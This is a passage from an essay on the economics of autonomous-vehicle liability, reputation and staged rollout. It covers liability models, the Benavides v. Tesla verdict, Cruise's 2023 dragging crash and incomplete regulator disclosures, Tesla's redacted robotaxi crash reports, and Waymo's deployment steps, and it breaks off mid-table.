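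The liability rule also affects whether the company launches. Suppose the service is worth $7 million a year more than the trips it replaces, before safety and crash costs. Human drivers would have done $6 million of harm on those trips, while the fleet does $9 million even after the company spends $5 million a year on thorough safety work. Under full strict liability the company would lose $7 million a year, so it doesn't launch. Under negligence it owes nothing for the harm, makes $2 million and launches, although society is $1 million worse off. A court could prevent this by treating the launch itself as careless, but the usual test for a design defect compares the car with a better version of itself rather than with a human driver.

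### When both cars drive themselves

Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that even true strict liability would deter too little once nearly all cars drive themselves. In his example, two cars crash and each suffers $25,000 of damage. With no liability, each owner bears their own $25,000 loss. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000 in return, so each still loses $25,000, the same as with no liability.

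In symbols, let x be what a car costs to build (safer cars cost more), N the number of close encounters it has in a year, q(x) the chance that an encounter ends in a crash, and h the loss to each car. The best x for society minimises

x + 2·N·q(x)·h

but the owner, with or without strict liability, minimises

x + N·q(x)·h

In Shavell's example, spending another $1,000 on a $30,000 car cuts the chance of a crash from 0.3% to 0.25% per encounter. Over 50 encounters a year, that prevents 0.025 crashes, which saves society $1,250 but the buyer only $625. The buyer therefore won't pay $1,000 for the safety feature, even though it saves society more than that.

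Making manufacturers liable doesn't help in this model. They charge a fee for each mile driven to recover the damages they pay, and the fee reflects only the $25,000 they owe the other side. The other manufacturer covers the buyer's own loss. A fault rule does lead manufacturers to build a safe car if courts can set the right standard, but people then travel too much because they don't pay for the harm that even a safe car does to others.

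Shavell proposes that the owner or manufacturer of each car pay damages to the state instead of the victim. If a crash causes each side a $25,000 loss, each bears its own loss and pays the state $25,000 for the other's, so each faces the full $50,000. Together they bear $100,000 for a $50,000 crash because each side decides separately how safe a car to use and how far to travel, and each has to face the whole cost of its own decision. Victims would rely on their own insurance. Both sides would save money by hiding the crash, so the scheme needs cars that record crashes and report them automatically.

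Shavell's argument has less force for the robotaxis of 2026, which mostly encounter human-driven cars and pedestrians. When a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, so a company that had to compensate her in full would bear nearly the whole cost. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for careless victims, may work tolerably well in such cases. His claim that manufacturer liability changes nothing also depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. If they can't tell, a manufacturer without liability earns nothing extra by making a safer car, and strict liability gives it an incentive to do so.

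### When people share the road

In mixed traffic, liability affects human drivers too. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) model a single maker of autonomous cars that competes with conventional ones in *Car accidents in the age of robots*. Some drivers find careful driving more of a burden than others do. Under negligence, a human driver who takes enough care owes no damages, so buying an autonomous car spares her only the effort of driving carefully. Under strict liability, she owes damages for a crash even if she was careful, so buying an autonomous car spares her those as well. More people therefore buy one, and the maker has more reason to invest in preventing crashes. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers is the best of the rules they compare, though the case is less clear when victims could also prevent crashes by taking care.

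They find that users of autonomous cars would travel as much as possible, since the manufacturer pays for the crashes. Like Shavell, they suggest a payment to a third party such as the state, but in their scheme users make this payment and the manufacturer still pays damages to victims.

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, look at how people behave around the cars. In their game, the manufacturer chooses how good its sensors are, and human drivers then choose how carefully to drive. The law divides the loss from a crash by comparing how far each side met its standard of care. With c for the care taken and σ for the standard required, the manufacturer's share is

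(σ_A/c_A) / (σ_A/c_A + σ_H/c_H)

where A stands for the autonomous car and H for the human driver. If the two standards are equal and the car takes twice as much care as the driver, the manufacturer pays a third of the loss. If the law expects twice as much from the car, it pays half.

In simulations by Di and colleagues, human drivers take less care around autonomous cars than around each other because they count on the software to avoid a crash. This offsets some of the safety gain, though total crashes still fall as autonomous cars spread. But if the manufacturer cares far more about sensor costs than about crash losses, it builds cars that drive less carefully than people do, and crashes rise with the number of autonomous cars until those make up about 40% of traffic. Di and colleagues say this case may not be realistic. They use illustrative numbers throughout and assume that drivers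 can tell which cars are autonomous.

### Should manufacturers pay for every crash?

The Cato article proposes replacing the current rules with "automaker enterprise liability". Anyone hurt in a crash could collect compensation from the vehicle's manufacturer without having to prove carelessness or a defect. This would also apply to human-driven cars, so car prices would include crash costs that health insurers and taxpayers now cover. If driverless cars crashed less, a smaller amount would be added to their price, which would give them an advantage over human-driven cars.

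One weakness of the plan as a check on early release is that it would probably cover only medical bills, lost income and property damage. The same article cites estimates that pain and suffering come to more than twice the economic losses from car crashes. On those estimates, manufacturers would pay for less than a third of the harm, though they would pay in every crash.

The other weakness is that treating all cars alike, though better for competition, would allow the sale of self-driving cars that are more dangerous than conventional ones. Conventional cars would lose the $1,300 subsidy that makes full liability so demanding in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model. A firm could then sell a self-driving car with about 10 crashes a year per 100 cars, compared with 7.4 for conventional ones, because the keenest buyer would pay $1,000 extra for it.

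Brookings, by contrast, argued against broad new liability laws. Its paper reasoned that courts had spent half a century adapting product liability to new technology, and that the prospect of lawsuits would give manufacturers very strong reasons to make their cars safe. When the paper was published, Google's self-driving cars had covered only about 500,000 miles. The most thorough test of this view since then has been a case about driver assistance.

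### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was injured.

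McGee settled separately with the victims' side, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. The judge had already dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect, according to Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm writing from the defence side. The trial was therefore about design, warnings and whether Tesla deserved punishment. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways: it let McGee use it on a road it wasn't meant for, it checked his attention through his hands on the wheel rather than with a camera, and its automatic braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

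Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, of which Tesla owed $23.1 million. Tesla owed another $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, and the two awards imply total harm of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

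Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. If fault were divided as it was in that verdict, a driver who sued would recover nothing in most states.

| Outcome, with the same car and the same division of fault | Tesla's payment as a share of the harm |
|---|---|
| The injured person is the driver, in most states | 0% |
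| Bystanders, compensation only | 33% |
| Bystanders, punitive damages equal to compensation | 66% |
| Bystanders, punitive damages three times compensation | 132% |
| Bystanders, the verdict as it stands | 188% |

The two middle rows with punitive damages show reductions that Tesla has asked for. Tesla mainly argues that it should owe nothing, but it also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

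Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to apply the three-to-one cap (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict.

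By then, seven and a half years had passed since the crash. If a company discounts future costs at 3% a year, a payment delayed that long counts for about 80% of its face value, unless the court adds interest.

### The driver as a shield

McGee's 67% share is about $86 million. The victims can't collect that from Tesla, and few private drivers could pay anything close to it. His lapse therefore saved Tesla a great deal of money, even though the jury accepted that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

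An experiment suggests that this wasn't limited to one jury. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. People mainly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Criminal law can show a similar pattern. Di and colleagues recount that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

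A company loses this protection if it takes the driver out. If the same $129 million crash had involved a defective robotaxi with nobody else to blame, compensation alone would have cost the company three times as much. This gives companies a real reason not to go driverless too early. But it also means that defects in driver assistance cost a company less than defects in a driverless car, so it may prefer to leave its customer legally responsible long after the customer has stopped watching the road.

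### Harm that never reaches the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million left faces a 3% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $15 million, but the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $1.5 million and it will ignore the other nine-tenths of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance helps, but the $5 million that California requires of autonomous vehicle companies would cover only 1% of a $500 million loss. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, and Zoox's parent, Amazon, could pay in full, so liability is a stronger check on Waymo and Zoox than on a start-up that is running out of money.

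Proving a claim is hard even against a rich company. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed expert witnesses on vehicle design, and the two sides fought over how Tesla had handled the data from McGee's car. Such a case may be worth bringing over a death, but hardly over a broken wrist. A robotaxi company may pay a small claim without contesting it, since a defense also costs money, but then nobody has to establish what was wrong with the software.

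Dividing the fault also reduces awards in ordinary product cases. The Fifth Circuit (2023), another federal appeals court, upheld an award to the family of a 17-year-old who had been driving a Honda. The jury put the damages at $21.4 million, but after the court apportioned responsibility, the family received nearly $5 million, less than a quarter of that amount.

A company that settles confidentially still pays, so it largely keeps its incentive to prevent harm. But the next victim's lawyer, insurers and customers don't learn what the company's documents showed. The company may pay extra for that secrecy if it expects many similar claims. Electrek reports that dozens of cases like *Benavides* are in progress against Tesla.

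Arbitration clauses keep disputes away from juries and usually out of public view. In 2023 a federal judge in California ordered several Tesla owners to individually arbitrate their claims that the company had misled them about its driver-assistance features. A robotaxi company can put a similar clause in the terms that riders accept in its app. Pedestrians and people in other cars haven't accepted those terms, so they can still sue in open court. The company therefore has more to fear from hurting bystanders than from hurting its own passengers, although passengers can stop using the service.

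### When juries charge too much

Liability can also make a firm pay for more than the harm its cars cause. Gary Marchant and Rida Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), warned that juries might be hard on the makers of autonomous cars even if those cars were safer than human drivers overall. A jury sees the person the car hurt, but not the people who would have died if humans had been driving.

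Juries may even blame a company whose car was not at fault. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments about crashes that somebody else had caused. When the blameless vehicle was autonomous, people paid more attention to it and more readily imagined how it might have avoided the crash. They then held its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. But these people were judging written scenarios, while real jurors hear evidence, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other.

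If juries behaved this way, companies would pay for some crashes that no software could have avoided. That would make every mile more expensive and could keep a safer car off the road. But some liability for a "blameless" car might improve its driving, because it would offset the rival externality described earlier, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent crashes that other drivers cause.

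The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a broader complaint about *Benavides* in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), calling the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that because Tesla offered one new safety technology, the jury punished it for not offering several more, and that other companies will respond by offering none. It adds that the missing features had drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. According to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026), an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that such verdicts instead encourage companies to make better and safer products.

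Each side has a financial interest in its answer, and one verdict can't settle the matter. Deterrence depends on the average payment over all the crashes that a company's design helps to cause. Suppose ten such crashes do equal harm, and the company pays 188% of the harm in one and 15% in each of the other nine. It has paid only about a third of the total harm, even though the largest verdict looks excessive. Economists defend punitive damages because they can make up this difference. If a company pays for only one crash in three, charging it triple for that crash covers the harm from all three. Florida's test instead requires egregious wrongdoing.

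The Chamber's argument is stronger on unpredictability. If a company might pay 0% or 188% of the harm, depending on who was standing where, its engineers can learn little from that liability about which feature to build next. The company could easily spend money on warnings and lawyers instead.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but only if it has a case under ordinary law. How much of the cost the company bears therefore depends on who buys the insurance. A robotaxi company pays the premiums for its own fleet, so a bad safety record costs it money directly. Owners of private cars pay their own premiums, so the manufacturer bears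 a cost only if insurers sue it or high premiums put buyers off.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and limits how far a firm can blame the driver. Every authorised self-driving system must have a company that answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, though she must respond to a request to take over. These protections don't cover driver assistance, so a British driver in McGee's position would still be responsible. The government planned to have the full regulatory scheme working in the second half of 2027, and the liability rules remain largely untested.

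The European Union still bases liability on a defect but has made defects easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by their updates or by failing to supply a needed safety update. This matters for a company that releases a car now and plans to fix it later. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Companies can't use contract terms to escape this liability.

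A victim may not need the directive, because national traffic law can make it easier to claim compensation. Germany, for instance, makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to a limit, and a robotaxi company is normally the keeper of its own cars. The directive matters more for cars that people buy, because the keeper is then a private owner rather than the manufacturer. Cars on the market before the deadline remain under the 1985 directive, which requires the victim to prove the defect.

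## Reputation and public permission to operate

A crash can cost a company money without anyone going to court. Riders may switch to another service, investors may pull out, and a regulator may suspend the permit that lets the cars run. None of them has to prove a defect first, and losing riders, investment or the permit may cost the company more than any award of damages.

For this to restrain a company that is tempted to release too early, outsiders have to find out about the failure. They have to blame the company for it, rather than another driver or driverless cars in general. And the people who blame the company must control something it needs. Suppose the cars have n serious failures a year, outsiders learn of each with probability p, they then blame the company with probability a, and each failure they blame on it costs it L. Its expected yearly loss is

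n·p·a·L

With two failures a year, p at 0.6, a at 0.5 and L at $100 million, the expected loss is $60 million a year. The company could save $30 million of that by halving n through better engineering or by halving p through keeping quiet, which is usually cheaper. Unless a company loses much more when outsiders catch it keeping quiet, protecting its reputation gives it a reason to hide failures as well as to prevent them.

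Riders notice harsh braking and long waits, but they can't tell from their own trips how dangerous a car is, so they depend on the news. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, someone who rode 800 miles a year would be in one about every 6,000 years, or every 3,000 years in a car twice as dangerous.

Pedestrians aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They have to complain to officials, who may not control the permits. San Francisco officials complained repeatedly that driverless cars from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), were stalling in traffic and blocking buses. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, still gave permits to both Cruise and Waymo in August 2023 (Mission Local, 2024). Two months later, Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars in California.

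### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

By 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was concentrating on growth. For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, Mathews (2024) interviewed former employees, who disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said staff had told the company that the cars weren't ready. Another said Cruise had tested thoroughly before its 2022 launch and had then cut or halted the fleet over small problems. A third source said Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

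At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise published findings by Exponent, an engineering firm, on why this happened. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before the collision. But it classified the car's collision with her as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over rather than stay put. A map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to. So the Nissan driver caused the woman's first injuries, and Cruise's software may well have caused some of the rest.

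Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate of 0.34 per million miles, human drivers would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance. One crash is far too few to judge by, but the count gave no evidence that Cruise's cars injured pedestrians more often than human drivers do. The crash did reveal a dangerous fault that every car in the fleet shared.

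### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the Public Utilities Commission. An engineer described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 a.m., and staff had the full 45-second video by 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed anyone in government, and it appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from one preparatory meeting.

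| Who | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A statement about the hit-and-run driver, and a video ending before the Cruise car hit the woman | It didn't |
| NHTSA | A video call with faulty playback and a written report that left out the dragging | Later that day |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California | A video call with faulty playback | 13 October |
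| City transit, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | During the meeting |
| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |

Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of these conversations. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. The city officials, who could see the video clearly, asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and the staff said yes. The DMV later said it had learned of the movement from another agency. It found out because Cruise had briefed several agencies and the connection worked in one of the meetings.

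Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had left out the Nissan. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead, reasoning that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA the same day. That is a fair point, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview the regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

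Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse because no bad connection affected them. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and its ten-day report and first described it on 3 November. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a fine and reformed its compliance.

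### The cost of the crash and the cost of the silence

| Cost to Cruise | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8–12 million | The crash |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million | Incomplete reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |
| Public Utilities Commission fine | $112,500 | 15 days of withheld information |
| Restructuring charges before GM decided to leave the business | About $1.06 billion | Mainly the halt in operations and the shelving of a purpose-built van |

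The settlement (Fortune, 2024) was large for a crash in which the police had found the Nissan driver "most at fault". The three fines for incomplete disclosure totalled $2.1 million, about 0.08% of the $2.7 billion that GM's Cruise division lost in 2023 before restructuring charges (GM, 2025).

Carrier Management (2024) reports that the smallest of the three penalties was the most the California Public Utilities Commission could impose. Cruise had first offered $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, the commission asked why Cruise shouldn't pay the legal maximum of $7,500 a day instead. The commission eventually collected the maximum but rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

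Fines of this size are too small to make honesty the more profitable choice. If a company expected full disclosure to cost it $20 million in delayed expansion, it would lose less money by keeping quiet and paying a $2.1 million fine, even if it was certain to get caught. Only the threat of losing its permits would give it a financial reason to disclose.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the crash and the company's lack of disclosure. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. One is that the cars were not safe for the public, and another is that the company had misrepresented safety information. The other two are broader findings of unreasonable risk, and the DMV's suspension order based one of them on Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging.

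The timing suggests that Cruise's silence mattered a good deal. The DMV had the full video from 13 October. Three days later its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, but that same evening one of them was still talking to Cruise about closing the incident and then moving on to its expansion plan. By 2 November Cruise already had a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary, and it recalled 950 units to install it. A candid company might have been suspended for only weeks or months while the DMV checked the fix. Cruise also had to regain officials' trust, which took much longer. This is a guess, though, and a company whose car dragged a person along the street could have lost its permit under any management.

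Cruise then took all its cars off American roads. Vogt resigned, other senior managers left, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and didn't mention the crash. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and expected to save over $1 billion a year by restructuring it.

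The crash and its handling probably hastened GM's decision to close Cruise, which GM might have made anyway. Cruise was already losing billions, and S&P Global linked the decision to GM's wider effort to improve cash flow and profitability. But on the day of the suspension, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had been promoting Cruise's expansion to analysts. The market also became more competitive in the 14 months after the crash, as Cruise carried no driverless passengers and Waymo kept growing.

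The Cruise case suggests that reputation doesn't reliably prevent early release, and that a wealthy owner is a safeguard only if it supervises closely before a crash. The loss was enormous, but it came too late to affect how Cruise had expanded. GM had a century-old car business to protect, much as Alphabet and Amazon have other businesses now. Yet Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself, so GM, which had the most reputation to lose, wasn't making the daily decisions.

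### When one company's crash hurts the others

When Vogt called the head of the DMV to plead against the suspension, he asked, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" He was appealing to the industry's shared reputation. Many people don't distinguish between Cruise and Waymo, so if one company's car crashes, the other can lose riders and permits.

Suppose a crash makes people trust all driverless cars less, which costs the whole industry L in profits. The company that crashed has a share s of the industry, and business worth G moves from it to its rivals. Then

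company's loss = s·L + G

rivals' loss = (1 − s)·L − G

Suppose L is $400 million and s is a quarter. If the public blames every company equally, G is zero, so the company that caused the crash loses $100 million and its rivals lose $300 million. The company suffers only a quarter of the damage it causes, so it will take too little care to prevent it. If $300 million of business moves to rivals, the company bears the whole $400 million and the rivals break even. If more than that moves, the rivals profit from the crash.

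On the day the California DMV suspended Cruise, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's request that the state reverse the "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles. A reversal would have hurt Waymo too, but the DMV suspended only Cruise. Waymo later became the largest American robotaxi service, so it lost little from being associated with Cruise and gained when its main local rival disappeared.

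A company that fears a careless rival has reason to police it. It can press for common safety standards, or publish its own crash data so that people can tell the two apart. But policing costs money and benefits the whole industry. If an inspection scheme costs $10 million and saves the industry $30 million, a company with a quarter of the market gains only $7.5 million from it and won't pay for it alone. Rivals can also win each other's customers, so each has a motive to exaggerate the other's faults, and outsiders will rightly discount their accusations.

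Share prices are hard to use as a measure of the damage from a crash. Waymo and Zoox are small parts of far larger companies, and Cruise wasn't listed separately from GM. The DMV suspended Cruise on the day of GM's earnings call, in the middle of a six-week strike, so any movement in GM's shares would have reflected all three.

Polls by AAA, the American motoring association, found that the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The share had fallen to 55% by 2022, then rose to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. In January 2024, three months after the crash, it was 66%. Cruise lost its permits without any visible change in national opinion, which suggests that a few angry officials mattered more to the company than national opinion did.

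### How much safer people want the cars to be

If people insisted on cars much safer than human drivers and could tell which cars met that standard, reputation would be a stricter check than liability. Surveys suggest that people do want cars to be that much safer. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. By comparing the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, they estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, so four to five times as safe would mean 0.75 to 0.94.

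*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 people, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One reason is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is 10% safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. The other is a general reluctance to hand decisions to an algorithm, which remained even when the researchers tried to correct it.

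These answers may not predict behaviour well. A survey respondent gives up nothing by demanding a car a hundred times safer, whereas someone who wants to get home at midnight has to weigh the risk against the fare and the wait. Waymo provides half a million paid rides a week, so many people are willing to ride, though they may be less cautious than average, and its safety record may have persuaded some of them. More important for early release, riders can't judge whether a car meets their safety standard if they don't know its crash rate. People in San Francisco rode in Cruise's cars for about two years without any agreed figure for how safe they were.

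### Crashes that outsiders couldn't read about

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after Cruise had shown how incomplete disclosure could harm a company. Tesla reported its crashes to NHTSA but asked the agency to keep parts of the reports confidential, including the written accounts of the crashes. Those accounts became public only in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes several of the crashes.

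In two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Neither car had passengers. In other cases, Tesla's cars clipped the mirrors of other vehicles, and one hit a dog, which survived.

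These crashes were minor, but the missing accounts mattered because they showed who had been driving. Without them, an outsider counting Tesla's crashes would have blamed the software for a remote driver's mistake, and couldn't have asked the more useful question of whether people should be driving the cars remotely. For the July crash, that information came out about ten months late.

Economic theory suggests that secrecy should backfire. A company with harmless crashes gains by publishing the details, so the public should suspect the worst of any company that doesn't. Tesla withheld accounts of fairly harmless crashes and kept expanding, so it evidently didn't expect withholding them to hurt it much. Most riders don't read federal crash data, so they won't notice a redacted column. Tesla said it was protecting confidential business information, which may be true, since details of how a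 system fails could help competitors.

The secrecy weakened public pressure, although NHTSA could read the accounts all along. But a regulator's knowledge also depends on what companies write down. NHTSA discovered the omission in Cruise's reports only by watching a video it had requested. Cruise then reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four more. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so a regulator would have had little reason to ask for the video.

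### Losing permission for other reasons

The public can also reject a company for reasons that have little to do with how its cars drive. In Washington, D.C., the law allows tests only with a human safety driver. A bill before the city council in November 2026 would have made driverless taxis possible by 2028, with a limit of 200 cars per company and 800 in all. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that the bill also included protections for people in crashes and gave ride-hailing drivers the right to organise. Waymo had been testing in the city for two years and by July had driven more than 300,000 miles there.

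The DC council's transport and environment committee rejected the bill. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* describes months of pressure from unions over safety and lost jobs. Members who voted no said they weren't against the technology but didn't want to rush. They mentioned workers' rights, motorcades, protests and crowded pavements. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, said the technology was "still in the test phase" and that the city couldn't be "a guinea pig".

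Some of these are real safety questions. A good record in Phoenix gives little idea of how a car will behave when a presidential motorcade closes the street. But making the car safer doesn't address the argument about jobs. An excellent robotaxi will spread faster than a poor one, so it is a greater threat to a taxi driver's income.

Suppose a city council refuses permission to operate 60% of the time, whatever a company's crash rate. The refusals keep out dangerous cars, but also cars that would have prevented injuries. They reduce what any company can expect to earn there by 60% and give it no reason to make its car safer. If the chance of refusal instead rose from 20% for a car twice as safe as human drivers to 90% for one that was no safer, companies could have a strong reason to keep testing. The council would need crash data it trusted, and members willing to vote according to that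 data when drivers in their wards stood to lose work.

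## How a staged rollout works and how it is reversed

Lawsuits and lost permits come after a crash, so they can't protect the people in the first one, but a staged rollout can keep their number small. The company releases its cars in steps, each exposing more people than the last, and moves on only when the evidence from the current step is good enough. If the evidence turns bad, the company goes back a step.

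### From simulation to open service

Most companies follow roughly this order. The last column gives conditions that a careful company could set for itself; they aren't legal requirements.

| Step | Who could get hurt | What the company learns | What should be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | How the software handles common and dangerous situations | It avoids simulated crashes at least as well as an attentive person |
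| Closed track | Test staff | Whether real brakes and sensors behave as simulated | The car can stop safely when one of its own parts fails |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Staff and other road users | What local traffic is like, and when the safety driver has to step in | The predicted crash rate without her is below the human benchmark |
| Driverless trips for employees | Employees and other road users | How the car copes when nobody can take over | No serious surprises, and remote staff can rescue stuck cars |
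| Driverless trips for invited riders | Volunteers and other road users | How pick-ups, drop-offs and passengers go wrong | Crashes and blocked roads are as rare as predicted |
| Open service | Anyone who hails a car, and many more road users | How often rarer and worse crashes happen | The record still beats the human benchmark as mileage grows |
| New cities, freeways or weather | People the cars have never met before | What is different there | The company has tested whatever is new with a safety driver first |

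Engineers also use the simulator to replay real drives. Where a safety driver took over, they simulate what would have happened if she hadn't. This requires modelling how everybody else would have reacted, which is particularly uncertain for pedestrians and cyclists, as Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Waymo also simulates emergencies in which another road user does something surprising. It used such tests to prepare for driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

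Removing the safety driver is the biggest step, because until then she prevents some of the crashes the software would cause. If she prevents nine in ten, a fleet that has one crash per million miles with her on board would have ten without her. Waymo took this step slowly. It made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, only 5 to 10% of them driverless. It passed one million driverless miles in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*.

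Starting with employees and invited riders only partly protects the public. These riders know they are trying something new and can report problems, but a cyclist beside the car faces the same danger whoever is in the back seat. She is protected instead by limits on how many miles the cars drive, and where and when they drive.

Each new city should repeat part of the sequence. Waymo planned to begin in Munich by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Compton reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa by September 2026, and that Waymo gave them access gradually.

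### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides that a car is ready. According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company holds a review before any safety-relevant software update, move into a new area or change of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists the twelve criteria reviewers use.

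| Area | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
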